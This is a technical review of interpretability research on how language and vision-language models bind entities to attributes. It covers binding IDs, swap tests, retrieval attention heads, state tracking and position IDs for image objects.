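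Activation patching with the same kind of pair could test a head by copying its output at the blank from a text that calls the technician "they" into one that calls the technician "she". If the predicted pronoun changes to "they", the head conveys what the text said about this technician, but if the prediction changes only when the occupation does, the head conveys the stereotype. The concept heads of OLMo-2-1B would be a good place to start, since 11 of them account for most of the model's accuracy.

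## How language models link entities to their attributes

A model that gives the technician the right pronoun must have linked the technician to "they". The text "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand" poses the same problem in a simpler form. To work out where Bob lives, a model has to link Bob to Thailand and Alice to France. A coreference head, which links mentions of the same thing, can't do this alone because the text mentions four different things once each.

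The link between Bob and his country can't come from training, because another text may place him in France. The model has to build the link from the text it is reading, so it must be somewhere in the model's vectors. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, looked for this link in LLaMA and Pythia models.

### A shared index

In their main tests, Feng and Steinhardt tell a language model that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then ask which city one of them lives in. They propose that the model numbers each person-country pair and marks both the person and the country with that number, which they call a binding ID. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose number matches Bob's.

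They also propose that the mark is a vector added to the token's content:

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k).$$

Here $e$ is the entity (Alice), $a$ is the attribute (France), and $k$ is the index of the pair, starting from 0. The $f$ terms represent content and the $b$ terms represent the index. The index vectors for names and countries can differ, as long as the model can match them.

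Two preliminary checks supported the idea. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced the vector of "France" with that of the first country in another text, the model placed Alice in the new country, but its answer for Bob stayed the same. When they swapped the two names' positions as used by attention, the answers hardly changed, so the model wasn't simply matching each name to the nearest country.

### The swap test

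The strongest evidence comes from exchanging the indices while leaving the content alone. No one can observe $b_A(0)$ or $b_A(1)$ directly, but their difference is easy to estimate. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the vectors of the second country over many texts and subtracted the average for the first country. The countries varied from text to text, so their content cancelled out and left

$$\Delta_A = b_A(1) - b_A(0).$$

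Adding $\Delta_A$ to the vector of "France" gives $f_A(\text{France}) + b_A(1)$, the vector of France with Thailand's index. Subtracting $\Delta_A$ from the vector of "Thailand" gives the vector of Thailand with France's index. The same procedure works for the names.

The table shows each word's index after the edit, the country the theory predicts for Alice, and LLaMA-30B's accuracy on questions about the first and second person. Accuracy here means agreement with the original text.

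| Indices swapped | Alice | Bob | France | Thailand | Prediction for Alice | Accuracy, first person | Accuracy, second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | France | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Thailand | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Thailand | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | France | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The score compares only the two candidate answers, so a model that had just lost the link would score about 0.5. A score near 0 means the model consistently gave the other person's answer. Damage is an even less likely explanation for the last row, because a second edit of the same kind reversed the effect of the first. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

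The index also seems fairly general. In texts with three people, where guessing would give an accuracy of 0.33, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the indices with ones estimated from other tasks. Indices from a task about coloured shapes gave an accuracy of 0.71, compared with 0.88 for indices from the original task. Indices from short biographies, where the attributes are several tokens long, gave only 0.47. For one question-answering task, the model used a different mechanism, which they call direct binding, instead of indices.

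Mathematically, a shared index is a grouping, because the relation "has the same index" is symmetric and transitive. Alice and France are in one group, and Bob and Thailand are in another. If Alice and Bob both live in Shanghai and the text mentions the city twice, they stay in separate groups because each mention gets its own index. "Alice and Bob live in Shanghai" would be harder, since one token would need two indices. The tasks don't test this case, because they pair every entity with its own attribute.

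### The index follows the order of mention

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that the index encodes order of mention, which they call the ordering ID. Their texts describe seven objects in seven boxes ("The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M" and so on) and end with "Box Z contains the". They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the vectors of the box labels. In layer 8 of Llama-2-7B, the labels lined up along one direction in order of mention.

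Dai and colleagues then moved the vector of "Z" along this direction in equal steps. In one example, the answer changed from "coffee" to "stone" after one step and to "map" after two. It stayed at "map" after three steps, then changed to the fifth object after four, skipping the coat. They explain that each index covers a range of values, so a step can stay within a range or jump over one. The index is therefore more like a position on a scale than a separate label for each pair.

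Order of mention differs from token position. Adding "I will find out that" to the start of the text shifts every later token, but Box Z is still the first box mentioned. Dai and colleagues used such texts to separate the two, and conclude that the direction encodes order of mention. This is compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's result for names that traded places, because they moved the vectors after the model had computed them, when each vector already contained its place in the order.

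### Three ways to find Ann's favourite

With only two people, everyone is first or last. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 clauses and found that order alone was not enough. They ran a model on pairs of texts like these:

| Clause | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
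| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They copied the vector of the last token from the second text into the first, at a layer just before the model retrieves the answer. The new answer depends on what that vector encodes:

- With a *positional* mechanism, it encodes "second clause", so the answer is "jam".
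- With a *lexical* mechanism, it encodes "the clause with Ann", so the answer is "ale".
- With a *reflexive* mechanism, it encodes a pointer to the word "pie", so the answer is "pie".

If the vector played no part, the answer would still be "tea".

A decoder needs something like the reflexive mechanism because a token can't attend to later ones. For the question "Who loves tea?", the answer "Tim" comes before "tea", so the vector of "Tim" can't contain information about tea, and a search for tea would not lead to it. An earlier step has to get from "tea" to "Tim" and pass on a pointer. To check that this was a pointer and not the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used second texts whose answer, such as "cod", didn't appear in the first. Copying the vector from the second text into the first did not make the model answer "cod", but copying it one layer later, after retrieval, did.

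In lists of 20 clauses, the positional mechanism dominated at the start and the end. In the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many others came from nearby clauses, as if position were encoded only roughly. The other two mechanisms compensated. The lexical one mattered most when the answer came last in its clause, and the reflexive one when the answer came first. The pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, but only two of them did all ten of the study's tasks. The other seven did two.

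Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in one formula. The score of the answer in clause $i$ is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i = i_R],$$

where $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the clauses that the three mechanisms select. The first term is a bell curve that is wider for positions in the middle of the list. The other two terms each favour a single clause, with weights that depend on where it is. For Gemma-2-2B, the formula's probabilities had an average Jensen–Shannon similarity of 0.95 to the model's own. A purely positional rule that always picked one exact clause scored 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 for treating all clauses as equally likely.

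The 0.95 fit comes from runs in which copied vectors made the three mechanisms select different clauses. In ordinary text all three select the same clause, so the fit doesn't show how much each contributes to the model's answer there.

This also limits what the swap test shows. The lexical mechanism uses the name itself, so exchanging only the indices shouldn't fully reverse the answers in the middle of a long list. The clean separation of index and content may depend partly on the text being short.

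### Errors in longer lists

*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) also reports that an entity's place in the list was enough to help predict when a model would get its attribute wrong, with an AUC of 0.59 to 0.84 in seven models. Including the overlap between the entities' vectors raised the AUC by at most 0.005. This is slightly surprising, because Feng and Steinhardt found that models confuse index vectors that are close together, but the overlap between entity vectors may reveal little about the part that contains the index. The wrong answers also weren't especially likely to belong to a neighbouring entity, which doesn't fit Gur-Arieh and colleagues' description of models tracking position roughly.

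A model can retain the link between an entity and its attribute even when it answers wrongly. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, gave models eight pairs of a noun and an action, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one noun. They trained a probe to read the right action from the last token's vector. On the questions a model got wrong, the probe was right about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight actions.

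In a control, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept the list fixed and asked about each noun in turn. The probe's prediction tended to change with the question, which shows that the probe detects the link and not just which words occur. In a version with six pairs, they also pushed the last token's vector towards the probe's prediction. This raised accuracy in all eight models they tested, by 17 percentage points on average. A random push of the same size corrected fewer errors.

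In some failures, the right link reaches the last token but the model still outputs something else. In about two thirds of the failures, the probe on the last token was wrong too. In those cases the model may have failed either to store the link or to retrieve it, and probing the last token can't show which.

### The heads that look up a box

Feng and Steinhardt studied vectors and only speculated that some heads compare indices. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, identified heads that do the retrieval. They used path patching on Llama-7B, with texts that put seven objects in seven boxes and then ask about one, such as "Box F contains the". They found 72 heads in four groups, which work in this order:

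| Group | Token at which it works | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Structure Readers | The first "F" | Collect information from the clause about Box F |
| Position Detectors | The "F" in the question | Get the position of the right object from the first "F" |
| Position Transmitters | The last token | Bring that position to the end of the text |
| Value Fetchers | The last token | Use the position to attend to the object, and copy it |

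With only these heads intact and the outputs of all others replaced by averages, the model answered correctly 66% of the time, the same as with every head intact. Keeping the same number of randomly chosen heads instead gave about 0% accuracy, below the 14% expected from guessing among the boxes.

To find out what the middle groups of heads pass on, Prakash and colleagues copied the heads' output from a text where the answer was the third object, a computer, into one where the answer was the first, a document. The model then tended to answer "cross", the third object in the second text. This suggests that the heads pass on the object's position, since passing on the object itself would have produced "computer".

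The Position Detectors work much like BERT's coreference head, because they attend from a later mention of Box F to the earlier one. In this circuit, however, linking the two mentions is one step in finding other information, and the heads write a position rather than a name into the later mention. Their task is also easy because each label is a single letter, so matching identical tokens is enough to find the right box.

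The group names need some caution. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had two automated systems, both built on Claude Opus 4.1, reanalyse the heads. Both systems found several Value Fetchers whose behaviour did not consistently match the published description, so the label probably fits the group better than it fits each head.

### When the contents of a box change

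In all these texts, each fact stays true to the end. If a text describes objects being moved between boxes, a model could update its record of every box as it reads, or it could compute only the answer it needs once it reaches the question. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, May 2026) presents evidence for the second strategy.

Researchers gave CodeLlama-13B texts that describe seven boxes and then objects being put in, removed or moved. They trained probes on the model's activations at the last token before the answer. Probes for whether an object was in the box in question were nearly 90% accurate, compared with about 50% for guessing. Probes for which of the seven boxes an object was in stayed below 30%, compared with about 12% for guessing. The activations on the sentences that describe the changes didn't contain an up-to-date record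 of the affected boxes either. The model also doesn't seem to work through the changes one by one across its layers, since a box's earlier contents didn't become readable in earlier layers than its final contents.

Language models process putting an object into a box much as they process the original description. Tang and colleagues found the same four kinds of head in both circuits, although the early groups had few individual heads in common. Both circuits pass on positions in largely the same subspace, so the way positions are encoded seems more stable than the set of heads that handle them.

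The model handles removal differently, by marking the removed object, which makes the model less likely to name that object later. When Tang and colleagues erased the mark from the object's token, the object reappeared in the answer, but it did not when they erased the mark from the box label. So the mark the model uses records that the object was removed, but not which box it was removed from. Binding would need a relation between two tokens, and this mark is a property of only one, much as foreground selection falls short of grouping.

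The shortcut works as long as each object is in only one box. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote texts in which it should fail, such as one with a hat in Box 3 and an instruction to remove the hat from Box 0. Asked about Box 3, CodeLlama-13B wrongly left out the hat in 84% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. When a text removed an object and then put it into another box, CodeLlama-13B wrongly left out the object in 62% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in only 1%.

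### Redirecting the search after a swap

A month later, Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, reached a similar conclusion for texts that swap the contents of two boxes. For example, a text might say that Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, and then swap the two. Oh and Demberg found that the model keeps the original links between boxes and contents instead of storing the sock with R. When asked about R, it goes from R to S and retrieves the sock from the sentence that first mentioned it.

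One analysis describes five groups of heads. Binding anchors write information about a box at its label, and swap position transmitters carry it through the swap sentence. Position updaters use it to find the earlier mention of the right box. Dereferencers turn the result into an address at the end of the text, and answer retrievers attend to the object at that address. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of 672 heads were enough for 89% accuracy, compared with 100% for the whole model and 34% for random sets of heads. None of the 38 are binding anchors, so the information that binding anchors would provide must get into the vectors some other way.

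Oh and Demberg then applied the logic of the swap test inside the dereferencers. They estimated the difference between two indices separately for these heads' queries and keys, then shifted the queries, the keys, or both by that difference. If the heads match the index in the query with the index in the keys, either shift alone should redirect attention, and the two together should cancel out. The attention column shows the change in the log ratio of attention to the other index to attention to the original one.

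| Shift in Gemma-2-9B | Change in attention | Share of cases where the main target switched |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | −0.28 | 0.06 |
| Queries | 2.66 | 0.47 |
| Keys | 2.08 | 0.31 |
| Both | −0.12 | 0.12 |

This is direct evidence for the kind of head Feng and Steinhardt imagined. A change of 2.66 means the ratio grew about 14-fold, but the main target still switched in fewer than half the cases.

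The result carries over only partly to other models. In Gemma-3-12B, the pattern was similar but much weaker. In two Llama models, shifting the keys redirected attention, shifting the queries did little, and the two shifts together did not cancel out. Those models may store and use an index without comparing it this way. The main experiments also involve only three boxes and one swap.

### The same formula for image patches

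Li and colleagues took over the additive formula for vision transformers. They write the vector of patch $x_t$ as

$$h(x_t) = f(x_t, c) + b(x_t),$$

where $f$ contains the patch's features in its context $c$, and $b$ contains the information about which other patches belong to the same object.

Language models and vision transformers are partly alike in how they tell items apart. A few directions are enough in both. One direction captures the order of seven boxes, and three distinguish four identical cars. The identity these directions capture is also partly separate from content, since the cars look the same and the language model's index works with any name. Both kinds of index seem to come from position in the input, which is the order of mention for words and probably the object's location for patches, judging by the attention addresses that Sabri and colleagues found. Their edit to the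 query of a patch on one person redirected attention to another person, much as Oh and Demberg's edit redirected attention to another box.

The split between features and binding has much weaker support in vision than in language models. Feng and Steinhardt estimated their index by averaging over many contents, then showed that it worked when attached to new ones. Li and colleagues define the binding part as whatever information their trained probe uses. Their argument from identical cars assumes that matching patches have the same features and assigns any difference in position to the binding part, so location counts as binding by assumption. The probe's output also depends on the objects' class, which is content.

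Vision research also lacks a full swap test. Shuffling the binding part among patches made segmentation worse, but that corresponds to a score of 0.5 in the test with Alice and Bob. To match the drop to 0, researchers would have to exchange the binding parts of two zebras and find that the network now assigns each zebra's patches to the other.

An index of the kind Feng and Steinhardt describe should also link all patches of an object equally well, but the same-object signal fades with distance. Singal found another difference when he paired a patch on a part, such as the handle of a mug, with a patch on the whole mug. The probe linked them as often as it linked two patches on the mug. That is reasonable for the mug, but a single index per object can't represent the handle as an object of its own. Language models' positional index is also imperfect, becoming blurred in the middle of a list,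 so the comparison shouldn't hold vision to a stricter standard.

Training may explain why the index still seems cleaner in language. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch to continue patterns such as ABA or ABB with arbitrary tokens. When any token could fill either role in training, swapping the average vectors for the roles A and B switched the answer to the other pattern in 98% of cases. When each token always had the same role, the swap almost never worked, although the networks solved new examples of the same kind nearly perfectly. These networks had learned which token went with which role, so they didn't need a separate code for the role.

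Li and Webb found that the variety of the training data also determined whether a binding index emerged in a task that links entities to attributes. The architecture made no difference, and signs of the index appeared even in networks without attention heads. If the same holds for images, ordinary photographs do little to make a network learn a clean index, because neighbouring objects usually belong to different classes and the network can often separate them by class alone.

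## Vision-language models, where both kinds of processing meet

A model that answers questions about pictures has to match words to objects, so a clean index would be more useful to it than to a vision transformer trained only on photographs. It needs grouping and reference. To name the colour of a circle, it must identify which parts of the image make up the circle and what "the circle" in the question refers to.

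### How an image gets into a language model

A typical vision-language model has three parts, as Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) explain in *Counting Circuits*. A vision transformer, called the image encoder, turns the image into patch vectors. A small adapter, such as a linear map, converts these into image tokens, which are vectors that the language model can take as input. The language model then processes the image and text tokens as one sequence. In LLaVA-1.5, for example, the encoder comes from CLIP. Qwen2.5-VL merges every four neighbouring patches into one image token.

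Each token in the language model can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If the image comes before the question, as it usually does, the image tokens can't attend to the words, and their vectors are the same whatever the question is. Any grouping of image tokens therefore can't depend on which object the question is about. The words can attend to the image tokens as well as to earlier words, so one head could in principle link "it" both to "the circle" and to the image tokens that show the circle.

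### An index for each place

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, looked for an index of this kind in Qwen2-VL-7B. They showed the model coloured shapes and a caption that described all but one, and the model had to describe the remaining one. At the last token of the caption, the model's vectors first encoded where the remaining shape was (most clearly in layers 19 and 20) and later its colour and shape (layers 23 to 27). Assouel and colleagues call the code for the location a position ID.

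Take an image with a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and the caption "This is an image with a red square and a". The model answers in two steps:

1. *Position ID heads* work out that the missing shape is the one on the right.
2. *Feature retrieval heads* use "right" to attend to the circle's image tokens, and copy "blue" from them.

Suppose one coordinate of the keys encodes place, with $-1$ for the square's tokens and $+1$ for the circle's, and the last token's query is 3. The scores are then $-3$ and $3$. Each shape covers four tokens, so the circle gets

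$$\frac{4e^{3}}{4e^{3} + 4e^{-3}} \approx 99.8\%$$

of the attention. Neither "blue" nor "circle" plays any part in the match.

To find the heads, Assouel and colleagues patched head outputs at the last token from a run on a second image with the same caption. They used two kinds of second image, which separate heads that carry a place from heads that carry a colour:

| Second image | Answer if the head carries a place | Answer if it carries a colour |
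|---|---|---|
| Same shapes, places swapped | red | blue (no change) |
| Green triangle instead of the blue circle | blue (no change) | green |

The top row is the more convincing test because the right answer is "blue" for both images, so a shift towards "red" can't come from copying the answer. Heads in layers 18 to 21 caused this shift, and heads in layers 21 to 27 behaved as the last column predicts. The scores measure the shift in the model's preference, averaged over 50 cases, so a head can score well without changing the answer. For example, if "blue" normally leads "red" by 4 points and leads by 1 after patching, the head scores 3.

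In a further experiment, which did change the answers, the model saw four shapes arranged in a square and had to name the colour of one. Assouel and colleagues estimated the average difference between the keys at two places, then used it to swap the position IDs of two shapes. In the example above, this would add 2 to the square's keys and subtract 2 from the circle's, so that the same query matches the square. From layer 21 onwards, the swap made the model name the other shape's colour in 93% to 99% of cases. The experiment is similar to the swap test that Feng and Steinhardt ran on Alice and Bob.

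The published version, *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), covers seven models from the Qwen and LLaVA families, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. It adds a third set, the ID retrieval heads, which work earlier, at the words "red square", and retrieve that shape's position from the image. On computer-generated scenes with two animals, swapping the position IDs in any of the three sets changed the answer as predicted in more than 79% of cases in every model. These are the best results from a search over the number of heads and the strength of the change, so they somewhat overstate the effect.

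### Which step groups the image tokens?

In the 2025 version, the ID retrieval heads attended on average from the words for a shape to that shape's image tokens. This is similar to resolving a pronoun by attending to its antecedent, except that the antecedent is in the image and covers several tokens. Head 14 of layer 17 was an exception and attended mainly to the *next* shape in reading order.

The position ID heads (ID selection heads in the published version) attended mainly to the caption's words for the previous shape. They seem to get that shape's position from those words, where the retrieval heads have already stored it. The feature retrieval heads then look up an attribute, much as the Value Fetchers copy the name of an object in a box from a text. Because the feature retrieval heads' query specifies one shape, their attention map can separate it from another, which DINO's [CLS]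 maps often fail to do.

So none of the three steps groups image tokens. They all depend on a shape's tokens already sharing an index, and these experiments hardly test whether the tokens do. When Assouel and colleagues exchanged two position IDs, they chose which tokens belonged to each shape and changed them all by the same amount. Each shape was also a compact 2 × 2 block, so its tokens would have similar indices even if the index were only a rough location. Two interlocking objects, such as tangled snakes, would be a harder test.

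One result suggests that the position ID encodes more than a rough location. Assouel and colleagues placed a group of four shapes in different corners of a larger grid, so that the shape in the centre of the grid was sometimes the top left of the four and sometimes the bottom right. In the Qwen models, the position ID depended more on a shape's place among the four than on its place in the image. To compute this, a model has to use the positions of the other shapes. The difference was smaller in the LLaVA models.

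The index also gets worse when objects share features. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy on the caption task was 89.9% when the shapes had distinct colours and forms, but 51.2% when they shared them. Setting the ID selection heads' output to their average for the correct position, taken from the easier images, raised accuracy on the harder images to 62.3%, which closed about 29% of the gap. Across four models, this closed between 11% and 50% of the gap, so most of the errors probably arise elsewhere, for example when the model matches "red square" to an image with several red shapes. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) also links such errors to interference in attention between objects with shared features.

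### What the image encoder has already done

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, asked where the index comes from. They tested five models on images of three objects in a row or column, with questions such as which colour is to the left of the green square. In Qwen2-VL-7B, patching the last token again transferred a place in layers 20 to 22 and a colour from layer 23 onward, which supports the two steps.

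They then trained linear probes on the image tokens from the adapter's output, before the language model processed them. The probes classified tokens as lying on the left, middle or right object with almost perfect accuracy. Surprisingly, their predictions were also consistent on the blank background. They labelled tokens above and below the left object "left", for example, so the predictions formed vertical strips.

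The model uses these strips. When Cui and colleagues swapped the left and right strips between two images, while keeping the colours in place, the model named the square on the wrong side. Swapping only the squares' tokens had no reliable effect. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Assouel and colleagues, who changed the answer by editing only the shapes' tokens. The tasks differ, since one question names a shape and the other asks about a spatial relation, but neither group explains the conflict.

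The signal also matters in photographs. Cui and colleagues strengthened it in every image token and asked Qwen2-VL-2B how two objects in COCO photographs were arranged. Accuracy rose from 60% to 82%, compared with 65% when they strengthened random directions. They chose the strength separately for each question, which inflates the gain, but they report that accuracy still improved when they used other images to choose the strength.

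The strips provide the layout from the encoder before the language model starts, but they don't group a square's tokens, because the square shares its horizontal label with the empty space above it. Two objects in the same column would also share that label. To group tokens by object, a model would need to combine the layout with a signal that separates objects from background, or with the same-object signal that probes find in image encoders.

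The language model can also build an index of its own. Cui and colleagues replaced each square's tokens with those of a same-coloured square shown alone in the middle of an image, and replaced the background with that of an empty image. Accuracy dropped substantially but stayed above chance. After these replacements, exchanging only the squares' tokens in layers 11 to 20 did change the answer. This backup index is stored in the objects' tokens, just as the index for entities in a text is stored in the entities' tokens.

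Che and colleagues tested grouping more directly by training a quadratic probe on the image tokens inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B to predict whether two tokens belong to the same object. The probe's AUC rose gradually through the early and middle layers and fell in the late ones. The language model may add to the grouping it receives, or it may just make that grouping easier for the probe to detect. The data included images of black dots, but each dot fits inside a single image token, so only the photographs could have contained pairs of different tokens on one object.

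A different design could move more of the processing into the encoder. *Language Elicits Emergent Symbol Processing in Vision Foundation Models* describes a vision transformer that also takes language as input. The model develops separate stages for binding features and for locating the object the question refers to, all within the visual part of the network.

### Heads that count dots

Che and colleagues studied how Qwen2.5-VL-7B counts up to ten dots, which it gets right only 76% of the time. They patched each head's output from an image with a different number of dots, and 43 of the 784 heads had a clear effect on the answer. These included heads that read from the image and later heads that seem to assemble the number:

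| Head | Importance | Attention on the image | Share of that on the dots | Number readable from the head's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 26, head 26 | 0.80 | 3% | 3% | 55% |
| Layer 26, head 25 | 0.72 | 31% | 2% | 77% |
| Layer 18, head 10 | 0.52 | 94% | 13% | 3% |
| Layer 16, head 1 | 0.39 | 90% | 26% | 0% |
| Layer 19, head 17 | 0.10 | 94% | 48% | 5% |

Each image has 144 tokens and five or six dots, so a head that spread its image attention evenly would put about 4% of it on the dots. Head 17 of layer 19 puts about twelve times that share on them. But eight of the 20 most important heads put less than 4% there, including some that attend mostly to the image. A head's attention to the image is therefore a poor indicator of whether it attends to objects.

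A head that attends to all the dots selects the foreground without separating one dot from another. It can still help with counting, though only if it also attends to something else. If all its attention went to $n$ dots with the same value vector, its output would be that vector for any $n$. If the rest of the input together attracts $B$ times as much attention as one dot, the dots' share is

$$\frac{n}{n + B},$$

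which grows with $n$. For $B = 10$ it rises from 0.09 to 0.17 between one dot and two, but only from 0.47 to 0.50 between nine and ten. A head like this would distinguish small numbers better than large ones, as the model does. Che and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it shows that a model could count without giving each dot an index.

They also trained the model on 8,000 synthetic images, with and without an extra term that pushes attention towards the objects. On realistic generated images, accuracy rose from 73.5% to 79.8% without the term and to 82.3% with it. The test set has 180 images, so the term added about five correct answers.

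### What happens when researchers remove heads

Che and colleagues compared tasks by ablating attention heads, replacing each head's output with its average. For each task, they listed the 20 heads whose ablation most harmed performance. The list for counting had a Jaccard similarity of more than 33% with the lists for reasoning tasks, so about half of the heads were the same. The list for recognising colours shared few heads with the others.

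Assouel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-32B list and count three to eight shapes after removing some of its 2,560 attention heads. Accuracy fell to 0% when they removed the 250 heads that scored highest for position IDs and feature retrieval, but stayed close to 70% when they removed the 500 lowest-scoring heads. Guessing a number from three to eight would be right about 17% of the time, so the model probably stopped producing usable answers, and the damage may go well beyond counting.

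Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) covered more kinds of task in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*. They split 1,409 questions into 5,744 smaller ones and assigned each to one of eight functions. The function nearest to grouping is "high-level visual reception", which covers recognising objects and the structure of a scene. For each head, they used a probe to predict from the head's output whether the model was answering that kind of question or another. They counted the 10% of heads with the best probes as the heads for that function.

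Suppressing these heads usually hurt performance more than suppressing random ones, but the size of the effect varied widely. On questions about objects and scenes, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 86% with random heads suppressed and 17% with the selected heads suppressed. The 7B model scored 90% and 74%, respectively.

The effect mostly disappeared on OK-VQA, a separate set of questions about photographs. Suppressing the same heads cut the 3B model's accuracy from 54% to 7%, but the other five models changed by at most three points, and two of them improved slightly. Jiang and colleagues describe a significant drop across all models, but their figures for this test don't support that. The probes also identify the type of question, so a selected head doesn't necessarily attend to objects or represent which image tokens belong together.

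### No direct test of grouping and coreference

Vision-language models would be a good place to test object grouping and textual coreference in the same heads or with the same probe, but no one seems to have done so. Jiang and colleagues' eight functions do not include coreference, and Assouel and colleagues' captions contain no pronouns.

Vision-language models can resolve pronouns to things in a picture. *FewMMBench* (2026) found this to be one of the easier tasks in its collection for several advanced models. *Disambiguating Reference in Visually Grounded Dialogues* (Inadumi, Ueda and Yoshino, 2025) found that training a system on coreference in text also made it better at linking pronouns to objects in images. The two skills evidently have something in common, but the gain could come from better vectors for the pronouns, even if no attention head serves both purposes.

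In *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding*, Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi (2025) gave models an image of several 3D objects and a text describing them. They report that an object's image tokens and the words that refer to it share a binding ID, an index in their vectors. A shared index would group the parts of an object with its mentions, but the study focuses on the index rather than the heads that create it. A natural next step would be to add a pronoun to the text, swap the indices of two objects in the image, and see whether the same heads redirect both the pronoun and the description.

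Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing to Generalize* that vision-language models can outperform the language models they were built from on text-only tasks. They attribute this to visual data correcting shortcuts in binding. Both kinds of input must therefore be able to influence some of the mechanisms for binding.

The most thorough comparison of heads across images and text is *Same Task, Different Circuits* by Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025). They tested three models on five tasks, each with an image version and a text version. In one task, for example, the model counted the bananas in a picture or in a list of words. For each version, they searched for the smallest set of heads and individual neurons that preserved more than 80% of the model's performance. On average, the image and text sets shared only 18% of their components.

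Nikankin and colleagues then exchanged parts of these sets. The components that process the question and those that produce the answer worked about equally well for either form, even though the two sets contained mostly different components. Performance fell much more when they exchanged the components that process the image or the list. Different heads can therefore do the same job within one model, so finding that grouping and coreference use separate heads would not be enough to show that they are different computations.
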